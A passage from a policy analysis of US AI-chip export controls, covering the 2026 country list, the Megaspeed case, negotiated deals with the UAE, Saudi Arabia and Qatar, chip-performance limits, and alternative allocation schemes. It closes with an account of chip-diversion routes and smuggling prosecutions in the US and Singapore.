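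The Bureau of Industry and Security says it chose the five because of the risk of diversion. It describes that risk as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. These are different standards, since a risk can be above average and still be acceptable, and the Bureau doesn't give a number for either.

Most of the public evidence concerns one company, Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud business. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided its Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without processors, which suggests the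 chips were never installed.

A week after announcing the country list, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but didn't say that diversion had occurred. BIS listed three of the seven under Singapore, three under Malaysia and one under Thailand. One of the three under Malaysia is PT Megaspeed International, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. Malaysia's trade ministry, however, told reporters that only two were listed under Malaysia.

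The Megaspeed case therefore gives some reason to look closely at four of the five countries. None of the blacklisted companies is in Brazil.

Brazil, like most of the others on the 2026 list, did have data centre plans that the framework threatened. When CSIS reviewed the most affected middle-tier countries in early 2025, it put Malaysia first and India second, and also discussed Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, where one developer had proposed a 4.75-gigawatt campus. All but India are among the five countries on the 2026 list, and CSIS had noted that India's data centres were more closely tied to American cloud companies than Malaysia's were. So BIS may have been considering where large amounts of computing power would soon be in foreign hands, as well as smuggling. That is a guess from the pattern, and it doesn't explain why Thailand is on the list.

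### Adding countries and punishing governments

The Secretary of Commerce can quickly add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary includes no similar procedure for removing one, though BIS can amend its own regulations. It is accepting comments on this rule until 19 January 2027.

BIS also threatens governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may restrict imports from the country, downgrade its export-control status, require licences for chips sent there, blacklist the people and companies involved, or temporarily ban exports to them. The threat applies to every country, including those whose buyers need no licence, so Poland and India could also face these penalties if their governments ignore smuggling.

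Import restrictions could hurt a country far more than a licence requirement for chips. A country that builds few data centres but sells a lot of clothing or electronics to Americans might barely notice a limit on chips, but a tariff would affect it immediately. Because the threat is so powerful, the meaning of "tolerate" is very important. A government that knowingly protects a smuggling ring is clearly tolerating evasion, but it's less clear whether the same is true of a government whose customs officers can't tell an AI server from an ordinary one, or whose courts take three years to convict anybody. Punishing the latter kind of government might make it spend more on enforcement, but could also make it less willing to tell Washington what it has found.

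### How the governments replied

Singapore defended its reputation without attacking the rule. In a joint statement, its ministries for trade and digital development called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The ministries were also studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US authorities. Within two days, Singapore and the US agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). On 1 December, when the licence requirement was less than two weeks old, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, Jacob Helberg, praised Singapore's cooperation on export rules, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI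 data centres* (2026).

Malaysia's government told data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It went further after the United States blacklisted seven companies. Faisal's *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (2026) reports that the country's investment agency would write to every data centre operator, advising them not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country didn't want to be a transshipment hub between the United States and China and would scrutinise data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects.

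Much of the cooperation by Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore came before the announcement and did not keep them off the list. These replies are therefore weak evidence that listing a country makes its government cooperate. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November, three days before the announcement, that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country and whether they had done so lawfully. Indonesia had already carried out its raid. Singaporean officials had joined American ones in inspecting Megaspeed in mid-2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

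### Can a country move up?

The 2025 framework let middle-tier countries and their companies earn larger quotas, but it set out no route into the top tier. CSIS compared the middle tier to coach class on a train where passengers can upgrade to business class but not to first. It argued that a hierarchy's benefits must seem attainable even to those who will never get them. Forbidding a country to try to build a leading AI industry is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed.

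CSIS therefore proposed clear requirements for moving up a tier. If full top-tier status wasn't feasible, it wanted a "Tier 2A" for countries that had invested heavily in AI infrastructure and would agree to enforce export controls more strictly. In return, they would get higher national caps and faster approval for their data centre operators. BIS could revise the caps every year so that these countries didn't fall further behind.

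Published conditions let a government work out whether reform is worth the trouble. Passing a law on re-exports, training customs officers and prosecuting well-connected traders all use up money and political support. A finance minister is more likely to approve these reforms if the reward is definite, and local data centre companies, which would share the reward, have a reason to lobby for them. Every eligible government also receives the same offer at once, whereas negotiations take place one country at a time.

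Negotiation can work, though. After the 2023 controls, the Emirati company G42 spent months bargaining for Nvidia chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it eventually divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. There was no published list of conditions, so American officials asked for what they wanted from this company and got concessions that a general checklist might not have included. But the talks were slow and frustrated most of those involved, and officials concluded that they could not repeat the process for every country and deal. The 2025 framework was partly an attempt to replace such deals with standard terms.

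There are other arguments for keeping some discretion. A government can satisfy a checklist by passing a strict law and never enforcing it. Smugglers also change their routes, so conditions set last year may not address current smuggling. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security cited when it issued the framework, requires rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also flexible enough to adapt.

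But discretion gives governments less reason to reform if they can't see a connection between their actions and their placement. Singapore helped American investigators in 2025, went on the list in 2026 and received praise two weeks later, with no published account of what would get it off the list. Officials in Jakarta or Bangkok could reasonably conclude that placement depends on the latest scandal or an unrelated trade dispute, and that better customs checks won't change it. Checks might even count against them by uncovering more smuggling, and a government that expects this has a reason not to check.

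Published conditions can also lack credibility, because a later administration can withdraw them. CSIS thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would embrace and expand the 2025 framework, but four months after publishing the framework, BIS announced its repeal. A government that had rushed through an export-control law in February 2025 to double its cap would have gained nothing from it by May.

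Promotion also matters only to governments that want a lot of chips. Carnegie expected the framework to affect mainly the few countries with the ambition and ability to build major AI data centres. A small trading port that will never host a large cluster gains almost nothing from a higher cap, but smugglers can use it just as easily. The threat of import restrictions is probably a stronger incentive for such countries than promotion.

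For countries that do want the chips, it would probably be better to publish conditions that a government can meet by its own efforts and that American officials can check. For example, the conditions could require a government to answer data-centre inspection requests within a fixed time, share customs records on re-exported servers, and prosecute the smuggling cases it finds. Officials would still have to judge whether the enforcement was real. They could also keep the power to demote a country quickly, as long as they gave reasons and didn't treat a rise in reported smuggling as proof of failure.

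Singapore's talks with Washington are the first chance to see what the current administration will accept. If Singapore gets an exemption or a faster licence, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil will learn more about how to get off the list from those terms than from the rule's summary.

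## What can a tier be based on other than the country?

Country is a crude basis for deciding who may have an AI chip. Under the November 2026 rule, a Singaporean hospital that wants a few servers needs a licence, and so does a Singaporean cloud company that wants ten thousand. A government can instead sort orders by the size of the installation, the terms it negotiates with each buyer, the performance of the chip, or whether American customers are still waiting for that chip. The countries that supply chips could also decide together who may have them.

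| Basis | What triggers review | Who decides | What the buyer must give | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of installation | How many chips one company has in one country | BIS, joined by the host government for the largest sites | Monitoring, business details, inspections, then investment in the US | Many small orders |
| Negotiated deal | A request for a large volume | The Commerce Secretary and a few other senior officials | Whatever the two sides agree | What the next buyer will have to offer |
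| Chip performance | Processing power and memory bandwidth | BIS, case by case | Customer checks, and a price that covers a 25% tariff | What the chips do after delivery |
| Domestic priority | Unmet American demand | Whoever measures that demand | A place in the queue | Who gets the chips left over |
| Supplier agreement | Failure to meet common safety standards | An international agency and the supplier states | Regulation and inspection at home | Countries that make their own chips |

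### Size of the installation

In early March 2026, Commerce Department officials were working on a draft that did not use the old tiers. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), companies would have needed American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, regardless of destination. BIS never published the text, so public knowledge of it comes mainly from Bloomberg and Reuters. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) combines their accounts.

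Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received a fairly light review, and some could have been exempt from licensing. The exemption would have required the chipmaker to monitor the chips after export and the buyer to run software that stopped anyone from linking them into a large cluster.

Above 1,000 chips, a company would have needed clearance from the Commerce Department before it could apply for a licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the company would also have had to disclose its business activities and might have had to admit American inspectors. Reuters reported that buyers seeking up to 100,000 chips might need assurances from their own government, and that inspections would apply as an installation approached 200,000 chips.

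Under the draft, if one company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, that country's government would have had to join the talks. Bloomberg reported that the United States would approve such exports only to allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI, though the draft didn't set a ratio. Reuters, however, described investment and security assurances as alternatives. The difference would matter to a country like Estonia, which can promise to guard a data centre at home but can't easily pay for one in the United States.

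A GB300 has about 60,000 TPP, or 3.8 times as much as an H100, so the draft's lines convert as follows (assuming that Reuters was also counting GB300s):

| Line in the March 2026 draft | GB300s | H100-equivalents | Closest company limit in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of light review | 1,000 | 3,800 | 1,700 a year without a licence |
| Government assurances | 100,000 | 380,000 | 320,000 for a national validated end user in 2027 |
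| Talks and investment | 200,000 | 760,000 | Above every fixed quota |

The draft's top threshold is about fifteen times the 2025 framework's basic cap for an entire middle-tier country. An Indian company that wanted 80,000 GB300s by the end of 2026 would have exceeded its largest possible quota under the framework, equivalent to about 71,200. Under the draft, it could have applied with the Indian government's backing. A German company that wanted 3,000 could have bought them under the framework after signing a certificate, but would have had to go through clearance and licensing under the draft. The draft was therefore looser than the framework for many middle-tier buyers and much tighter for allies.

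Order size is a sensible basis for tiers if the concern is who can train the largest models. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 200,000 GB300s draw about 500 megawatts, and few organisations have a harmless reason to hide a site that large. But order size is a poor guide to smuggling, because a smuggler would rather place a hundred orders for 1,000 chips than one order for 100,000, and the draft gave the small orders the lightest review. The monitoring and anti-clustering software were meant to address this problem, so the bottom tier would have depended on technology that most buyers had never had to install.

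The top tier had a similar weakness because its threshold applied to one company in one country. Two companies with 150,000 chips each in the same country would have stayed below it, although together they had 300,000. According to TrendForce, the British company Nscale planned to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips across four sites in the United States and Europe. That total might not have triggered talks with any government.

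*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that inspections and customer disclosure would have turned data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia into something like American enclaves. A cloud company that refused to reveal its customers would have lost its chips. This objection is strongest for allies, which had accepted few such conditions before.

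Some American officials objected too. One White House official told Axios that the draft didn't reflect the president's statements on export controls or the administration's wish to export American AI. Another called it "a very, very early set of ideas". Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought the rule could do some good but had overly broad licence requirements. He said their worldwide scope raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. Nvidia's shares fell 1.7% and AMD's fell 2% on the day of the Bloomberg report.

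The Commerce Department confirmed it was discussing new rules but denied it was returning to the 2025 framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Tom's Hardware pointed out that parts of the new proposal looked more burdensome.

About a week later, on Friday 13 March, the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the review of draft regulations, showed that the draft rule had been withdrawn. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the notice gave no details, and that an administration official described all discussion of the proposal as preliminary. The quarrel inside the White House is a likely cause, but no official has confirmed it.

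### Negotiated deals

In the same statement about the draft, the Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had used in its Middle East agreements. The idea of matching investment in the draft came from those agreements.

The model was a technology partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which the two governments announced in May 2025 along with a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the first gigawatt as part of the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company that had earlier given up its Huawei equipment, would lead the consortium building the campus. PC Gamer, citing Bloomberg, reported that the UAE could import up to 500,000 chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American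 companies' data centres in the region.

American operators in the UAE got their chips approved first. The first round of permits didn't specify any for G42, and officials didn't disclose how many chips had been exported under them. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licences in September with "stringent" safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

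Later that month the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents. Under the 2025 framework, a vetted company in either country would have had a quota of 100,000 at that point. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies when the department announced the approvals.

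Tom's Hardware reports that recent licences for the UAE required it to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The UAE also committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University. On the same terms, buyers elsewhere would need twice the capital, which is easy for a sovereign wealth fund to find but impossible for most start-ups. Tom's Hardware concluded that chips would also become twice as expensive for these buyers, but this overstates the cost, because they would own part of an American data centre and may well make a profit from it.

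Approvals are also much better documented than deliveries. The 35,000 is a ceiling, and the Commerce Department's statement doesn't include delivery dates. In October 2026 Humain expanded its plans with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At 2.5 kilowatts each, 84 megawatts would run about 34,000 GB300s, but this is planned capacity and doesn't show how many chips are already running in Saudi Arabia.

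In July 2026 BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips sent to the UAE but exempted a list of approved buyers (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The list covers UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). Microsoft therefore doesn't need a licence for chips going to its own data centre in the UAE, but an American company that isn't on the list does.

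Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will judge each case by national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's compliance record. It doesn't set a quota for approved buyers, so a company goes from needing permission for each shipment to having no stated limit.

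The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they haven't "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again, which gives the U.S. government a second chance to bargain. The rule doesn't specify how an Emirati company would become American.

Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member of its new, more favoured country group that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control regimes. A former Commerce Department official said the rule would end arguments inside the administration over licences for companies like G42, which arose partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. An exemption removes the chance for officials to object to a particular shipment at the licensing stage, so BIS needs to be right about a company when adding it to the list.

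BIS justified the rule partly by calling the UAE a regional leader in export controls. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, neither of which makes a chip in Abu Dhabi less likely to end up in China.

The rule also committed officials to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had also secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, and she objected to the rule both for that reason and on national security grounds.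 These reports don't show that the business ties influenced the decision, but it is hard for officials to prove that they had no influence when the rule favours a company by name without giving a reason.

**Qatar.** In November 2026 the United States made a similar deal with Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values it at tens of billions of dollars in chips. iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) gives the reported limit as 300,000 chips through 2028: 100,000 for Qai, the national AI company, and 200,000 for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. If they were all GB300s, that would be 1.14 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 23 times the 2025 framework's basic national cap. The real figure could be higher, because the reported limit is on the number of chips, and chips bought in 2028 will probably be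 more powerful than GB300s. The security terms are unpublished, and nobody has reported a confirmed sale.

Qatar has far fewer data centres than Saudi Arabia or the UAE, yet Qai's ceiling is nearly three times the one Humain got a year earlier. There may be good reasons for this, but a fourth government in the region couldn't work out from the announcements what they were, or what it would have to offer to get the same ceiling.

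**Packages of American technology.** Three days after the draft rule was withdrawn, the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which comes from a July 2025 executive order. From 1 April 2026, consortia led by American industry had 90 days to submit proposals. A "pre-set" consortium offers everything from chips and storage to models, cybersecurity and applications, and keeps the package ready for any buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a particular deal and supplies only what that deal needs, so smaller firms can take part. The Secretary of Commerce selects the consortia after consulting other departments, including State and Energy.

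Unlike the tiers, which sort buyers, the programme sorts sellers. Fudan University expects this to give Washington indirect influence over where computing power goes, because Washington can work through a small group of approved suppliers without reviewing each project. The programme could also simplify purchases for governments with no experience of building data centres. But choosing a seller doesn't determine whether the buyer is trustworthy or how many chips it should have, so the programme can't replace export controls.

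### Performance of the chip

Another option is to let a buyer have older chips but not the best ones. The United States adopted this approach for China in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS previously presumed it would deny licences for chips like Nvidia's H200. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

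BIS set these limits to fit two products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but faster memory. A GB300 has nearly three times the permitted TPP.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, an exporter must show that the chip is already on sale in the United States and that exports won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples. The Chinese buyer can't be a military user, and must have procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must identify remote customers with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

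Total shipments of a product to China and Macau are also capped at 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. That is ten times the computing power that the 2025 framework would have allowed Poland over three years under its basic national cap. Because the cap is calculated separately for each model of chip, American companies' purchases of newer chips don't raise the limit on older ones. The cap will therefore probably become more restrictive as those companies stop buying the older chips.

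The United States collects the 25% charge as an import tariff. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country first. A presidential proclamation the same week put a 25% tariff on imported chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, which fit the H200 and the MI325X. It exempts nearly all chips for use in the United States, including those for data centres, research and start-ups, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that enter the country to be tested and sent on to China. Pillsbury notes that importers might avoid the tariff by bringing the chips in temporarily under a bond.

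Under this policy, BIS still presumes denial if the chips are going to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s therefore has a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur, even though an American inspector could visit the one in Kuala Lumpur much more easily.

It is unclear how many chips have gone to China under the policy. Reuters reported in March 2026 that deliveries had stalled amid national security reviews. In November, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on the shipments the Commerce Department had approved. Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the approvals cast doubt on whether officials had properly reviewed the security risks. Approved shipments may not be delivered, however, if the seller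 lacks supply or the buyer changes its mind.

Maxwell Roberts, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that the conditions could do little to prevent misuse because BIS would struggle to verify where the chips went and how they were used in China. If so, the rule could greatly add to China's computing power despite its conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders, of the Center for a New American Security, warned that exporting all the chips the policy made eligible could narrow the American lead. Supporters of such sales reply that a complete ban encourages China to replace American chips, while a limited supply of older ones keeps Chinese companies dependent on them.

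That argument also depends on how many chips a buyer can get. A developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, if it has the electricity and can connect them efficiently. So a performance limit delays a well-funded buyer only if something else, here the 50% cap, limits the number of chips it gets.

Congress may soon write a performance limit into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips from the GB300's generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older.

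### American buyers first

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act is based on the scarcity of chips. Fudan University describes it as barring chipmakers from exporting any chip above 4,800 TPP to foreign entities until they have met US demand.

A foreign buyer could do little to qualify under such a rule. Even with good security or a friendly government, it would have to wait until American orders were filled. The scheme depends on how it defines meeting demand, because demand depends on price and a chipmaker can always shorten the queue by charging more. If American companies would buy every available chip at the current price, the rule would in effect ban exports, even to Japan. In a glut it would restrict no one, and a Chinese buyer could order as freely as a Japanese one unless another rule stopped it.

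The act therefore needs an agreed price, a delivery date, and somebody to check the chipmaker's order book. American cloud companies would have a reason to order more chips than they needed if the extra orders kept supply from foreign competitors.

The GAIN AI Act has not become law. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking machines: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The GAIN AI Act isn't among them. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days.

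Its main idea is already in use for sales to China. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that they aren't delaying American orders. This requirement is easier to defend than a worldwide queue because it applies to a buyer the United States has other reasons to restrict, and it doesn't put an ally's hospital behind an American advertising company. But that month John Molenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned the Commerce Department that a worldwide memory shortage might make the supply conditions difficult to meet.

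### Joint decisions by supplier states

The United States has set the terms of every scheme so far. But it depends on a few other supplier countries, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, so some researchers have proposed that it set the terms jointly with them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III of that treaty forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Under the proposed agreement, an international AI agency would set safeguards for the most advanced AI systems and check whether each country followed them. Only countries that complied could import large quantities of the best chips. A country that failed could reform and be assessed again.

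Belfield sets out four stages. The suppliers would start by giving each chip an identity number and recording its owners in a register. As few as six companies might need to report to the register at first. The suppliers would next audit the chain of owners and hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip. They would then require security features in the chips. They would wait until the final stage to withhold chips from countries that rejected the agency's safeguards.

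AI chips look easier to control than nuclear exports in some ways. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. An agreement would therefore need only a handful of members to control most of the supply. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country that wants to keep up with the leading developers can't stockpile them and then ignore the rules for twenty years.

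Agreeing on inspections could be slow, as it was for nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for inspections in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, and Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and data centre owners could object for the same reason. Belfield suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen racks for tampering, which would reveal much less about a company's work.

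Belfield also expects some of the resentment that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused by dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. A common standard would at least let a country move into the permitted group by meeting it. But the suppliers, who would have the chips, might apply the standard less strictly to themselves.

Part of the case has weakened since 2024. Belfield argued that critics had to accept that the chip controls had strong support from both American parties and would continue. The controls have continued, but the US government has changed them so often that the Netherlands or Taiwan might reasonably ask whether an agreement would outlast the next administration. Belfield also predicted that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their access under a common regime. They have since found that they can get chips by negotiating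 directly, so they have even less reason to want a common regime.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the more ambitious aim of letting governments stop anyone, including American companies, from training models above an agreed amount of computation. Export controls would be one tool, alongside licences and caps on how many chips factories may produce. A production cap would affect every buyer, so governments would not have to decide which countries to trust, but the chipmakers' home governments would have to give up a great deal of revenue.

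Like Belfield, they draw on nuclear non-proliferation, and they add the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. They conclude that law, enforcement and verification have to work together, because without verification countries are tempted to break the rules in secret. Wassenaar also shows why membership matters, since it decides by consensus and Russia, as a member, can block decisions. A small group of chip suppliers would find it easier to agree, but it would look more like a cartel to everyone else.

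The closest existing example is Pax Silica, an American-led programme to secure AI and chip supply chains. Qatar joined in January 2026 (Middle East Eye, *Qatar joins US 'Pax Silica'*, 2026), and its state news agency linked the November chip deal to the programme. But Qatar still had to negotiate its 300,000 chips with the Commerce Department, so the programme has not replaced bilateral allocation.

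### Published quotas or discretion

A published quota lets a company plan. If an operator in Brazil knows in 2025 that it is allowed up to 270,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, it can buy land, sign a contract for electricity and borrow money against the plan. It also knows that a competitor with better political connections has the same limit. An operator that depends on a negotiated deal knows neither. Even G42, which has negotiated very successfully, has an approval that lasts only nine months.

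A fixed quota depends on a forecast, as the 2025 caps did, and officials can't easily set a number for circumstances they haven't foreseen. Unlike a uniform cap, Qatar's deal could be tailored to the country. It lets Washington put two thirds of the chips in data centres run by American companies, which suits a country with a lot of money and few operators of its own.

Discretion also lets officials ask for more, as they did when G42 gave up its Huawei equipment. But once everything is negotiable, the two sides can trade security for unrelated benefits, such as investment in American data centres, which doesn't make Emirati ones any safer. A country that invests heavily but has weak controls could get better access than a careful country with no money to invest. The public couldn't tell, because the investment pledges are public but the security terms are secret.

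Each deal also affects the next. The Middle East Institute (2026) described the approvals for G42 and Humain as a regulatory precedent. A government that sees its neighbour get 300,000 chips has little reason to settle for 35,000. Washington offends a partner if it refuses to raise the limit, but the limits have no effect if it agrees every time.

Officials can combine published formulas with negotiation. The 50% cap on sales to China is a published limit that rises and falls with American sales, so it needs no forecast. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar approach to limits on training, in which an expert panel would lower the threshold when developers can reach the same performance with less computation. A regulator could use formulas like these for ordinary orders and negotiate only over the few largest installations, where the details differ most and officials have time to examine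 them.

The March 2026 draft was structured roughly this way, but it required clearance for anything above 1,000 GB300s, so BIS would have had to examine thousands of routine purchases by allies along with the giant projects. A higher threshold for trusted buyers would have left more time for the large cases. Publishing the security conditions after each large deal would let Congress see whether the United States had gained security benefits or only money.

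## How do chips reach buyers who are not allowed to have them?

A company that is not allowed to buy AI chips can get them by breaking the rules or by finding a gap in them. A trader who lies to a server maker about who will use its servers and then sends them to China is committing illegal diversion, and it takes investigators to catch him. But Chinese companies that bought Nvidia's H800 before October 2023 broke no law, because BIS then controlled only chips with faster connections. BIS could stop those sales only by rewriting its rule.

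Some gaps depend on where chips are sold or used rather than on how powerful they are. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes a letter in which senators urged the Commerce Department to deal with several problems, including the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A sale from one US address to another isn't normally an export, so it needs no export licence. Barred companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, a practice the November 2026 rule restricts.

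### How illegal diversion works

Diversion mostly follows three routes, and smugglers can combine them. An intermediary buys chips and resells them, perhaps through several more traders, to a barred buyer. A false end user tells the seller that it will run the chips itself but is buying them for someone else. A barred company can also buy through a subsidiary in a country with easier access, and it may not need to disguise the purchase if the seller never asks who owns the subsidiary.

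All of these routes work because sellers know less about a chip the further it moves down the supply chain. Nvidia often sells to server makers and distributors, so even in an honest sale it may never deal with the final user. The law also depends heavily on what the seller knows, so a buyer who lies convincingly can break the rules without the seller being guilty.

### Court cases

Guilty pleas are the strongest evidence of smuggling, because the defendants have admitted the offence in court. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports (*U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $25,000 per H100, the price implied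 by CSIS's figures, that would be roughly 6,400 chips.

A much larger case is only partly resolved. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the alleged scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip controls. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another, Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges. Sun's plea is good evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't prove that Liaw joined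 it or that $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 people charged in six investigations since the change of administration in January 2025, over alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. If the Super Micro case is among the six, it accounts for a large part of that value.

According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore doesn't enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. Sending an H100 on to China in breach of American rules is therefore not in itself a crime under Singaporean law, so Singapore has had to prosecute people for lying to get the chips, which can be a crime.

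The main Singaporean case concerns a group of companies called Aperia. Police allege that from November 2023 to February 2025, three of its officers falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). In November 2026 prosecutors also charged two companies that had acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, along with an officer of both. They say the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe the servers had been obtained by fraud.

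AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that this brought the total to five people and six companies. The latest three defendants return to court on 4 January 2027. The officer faces up to ten years in prison on each of 41 counts.

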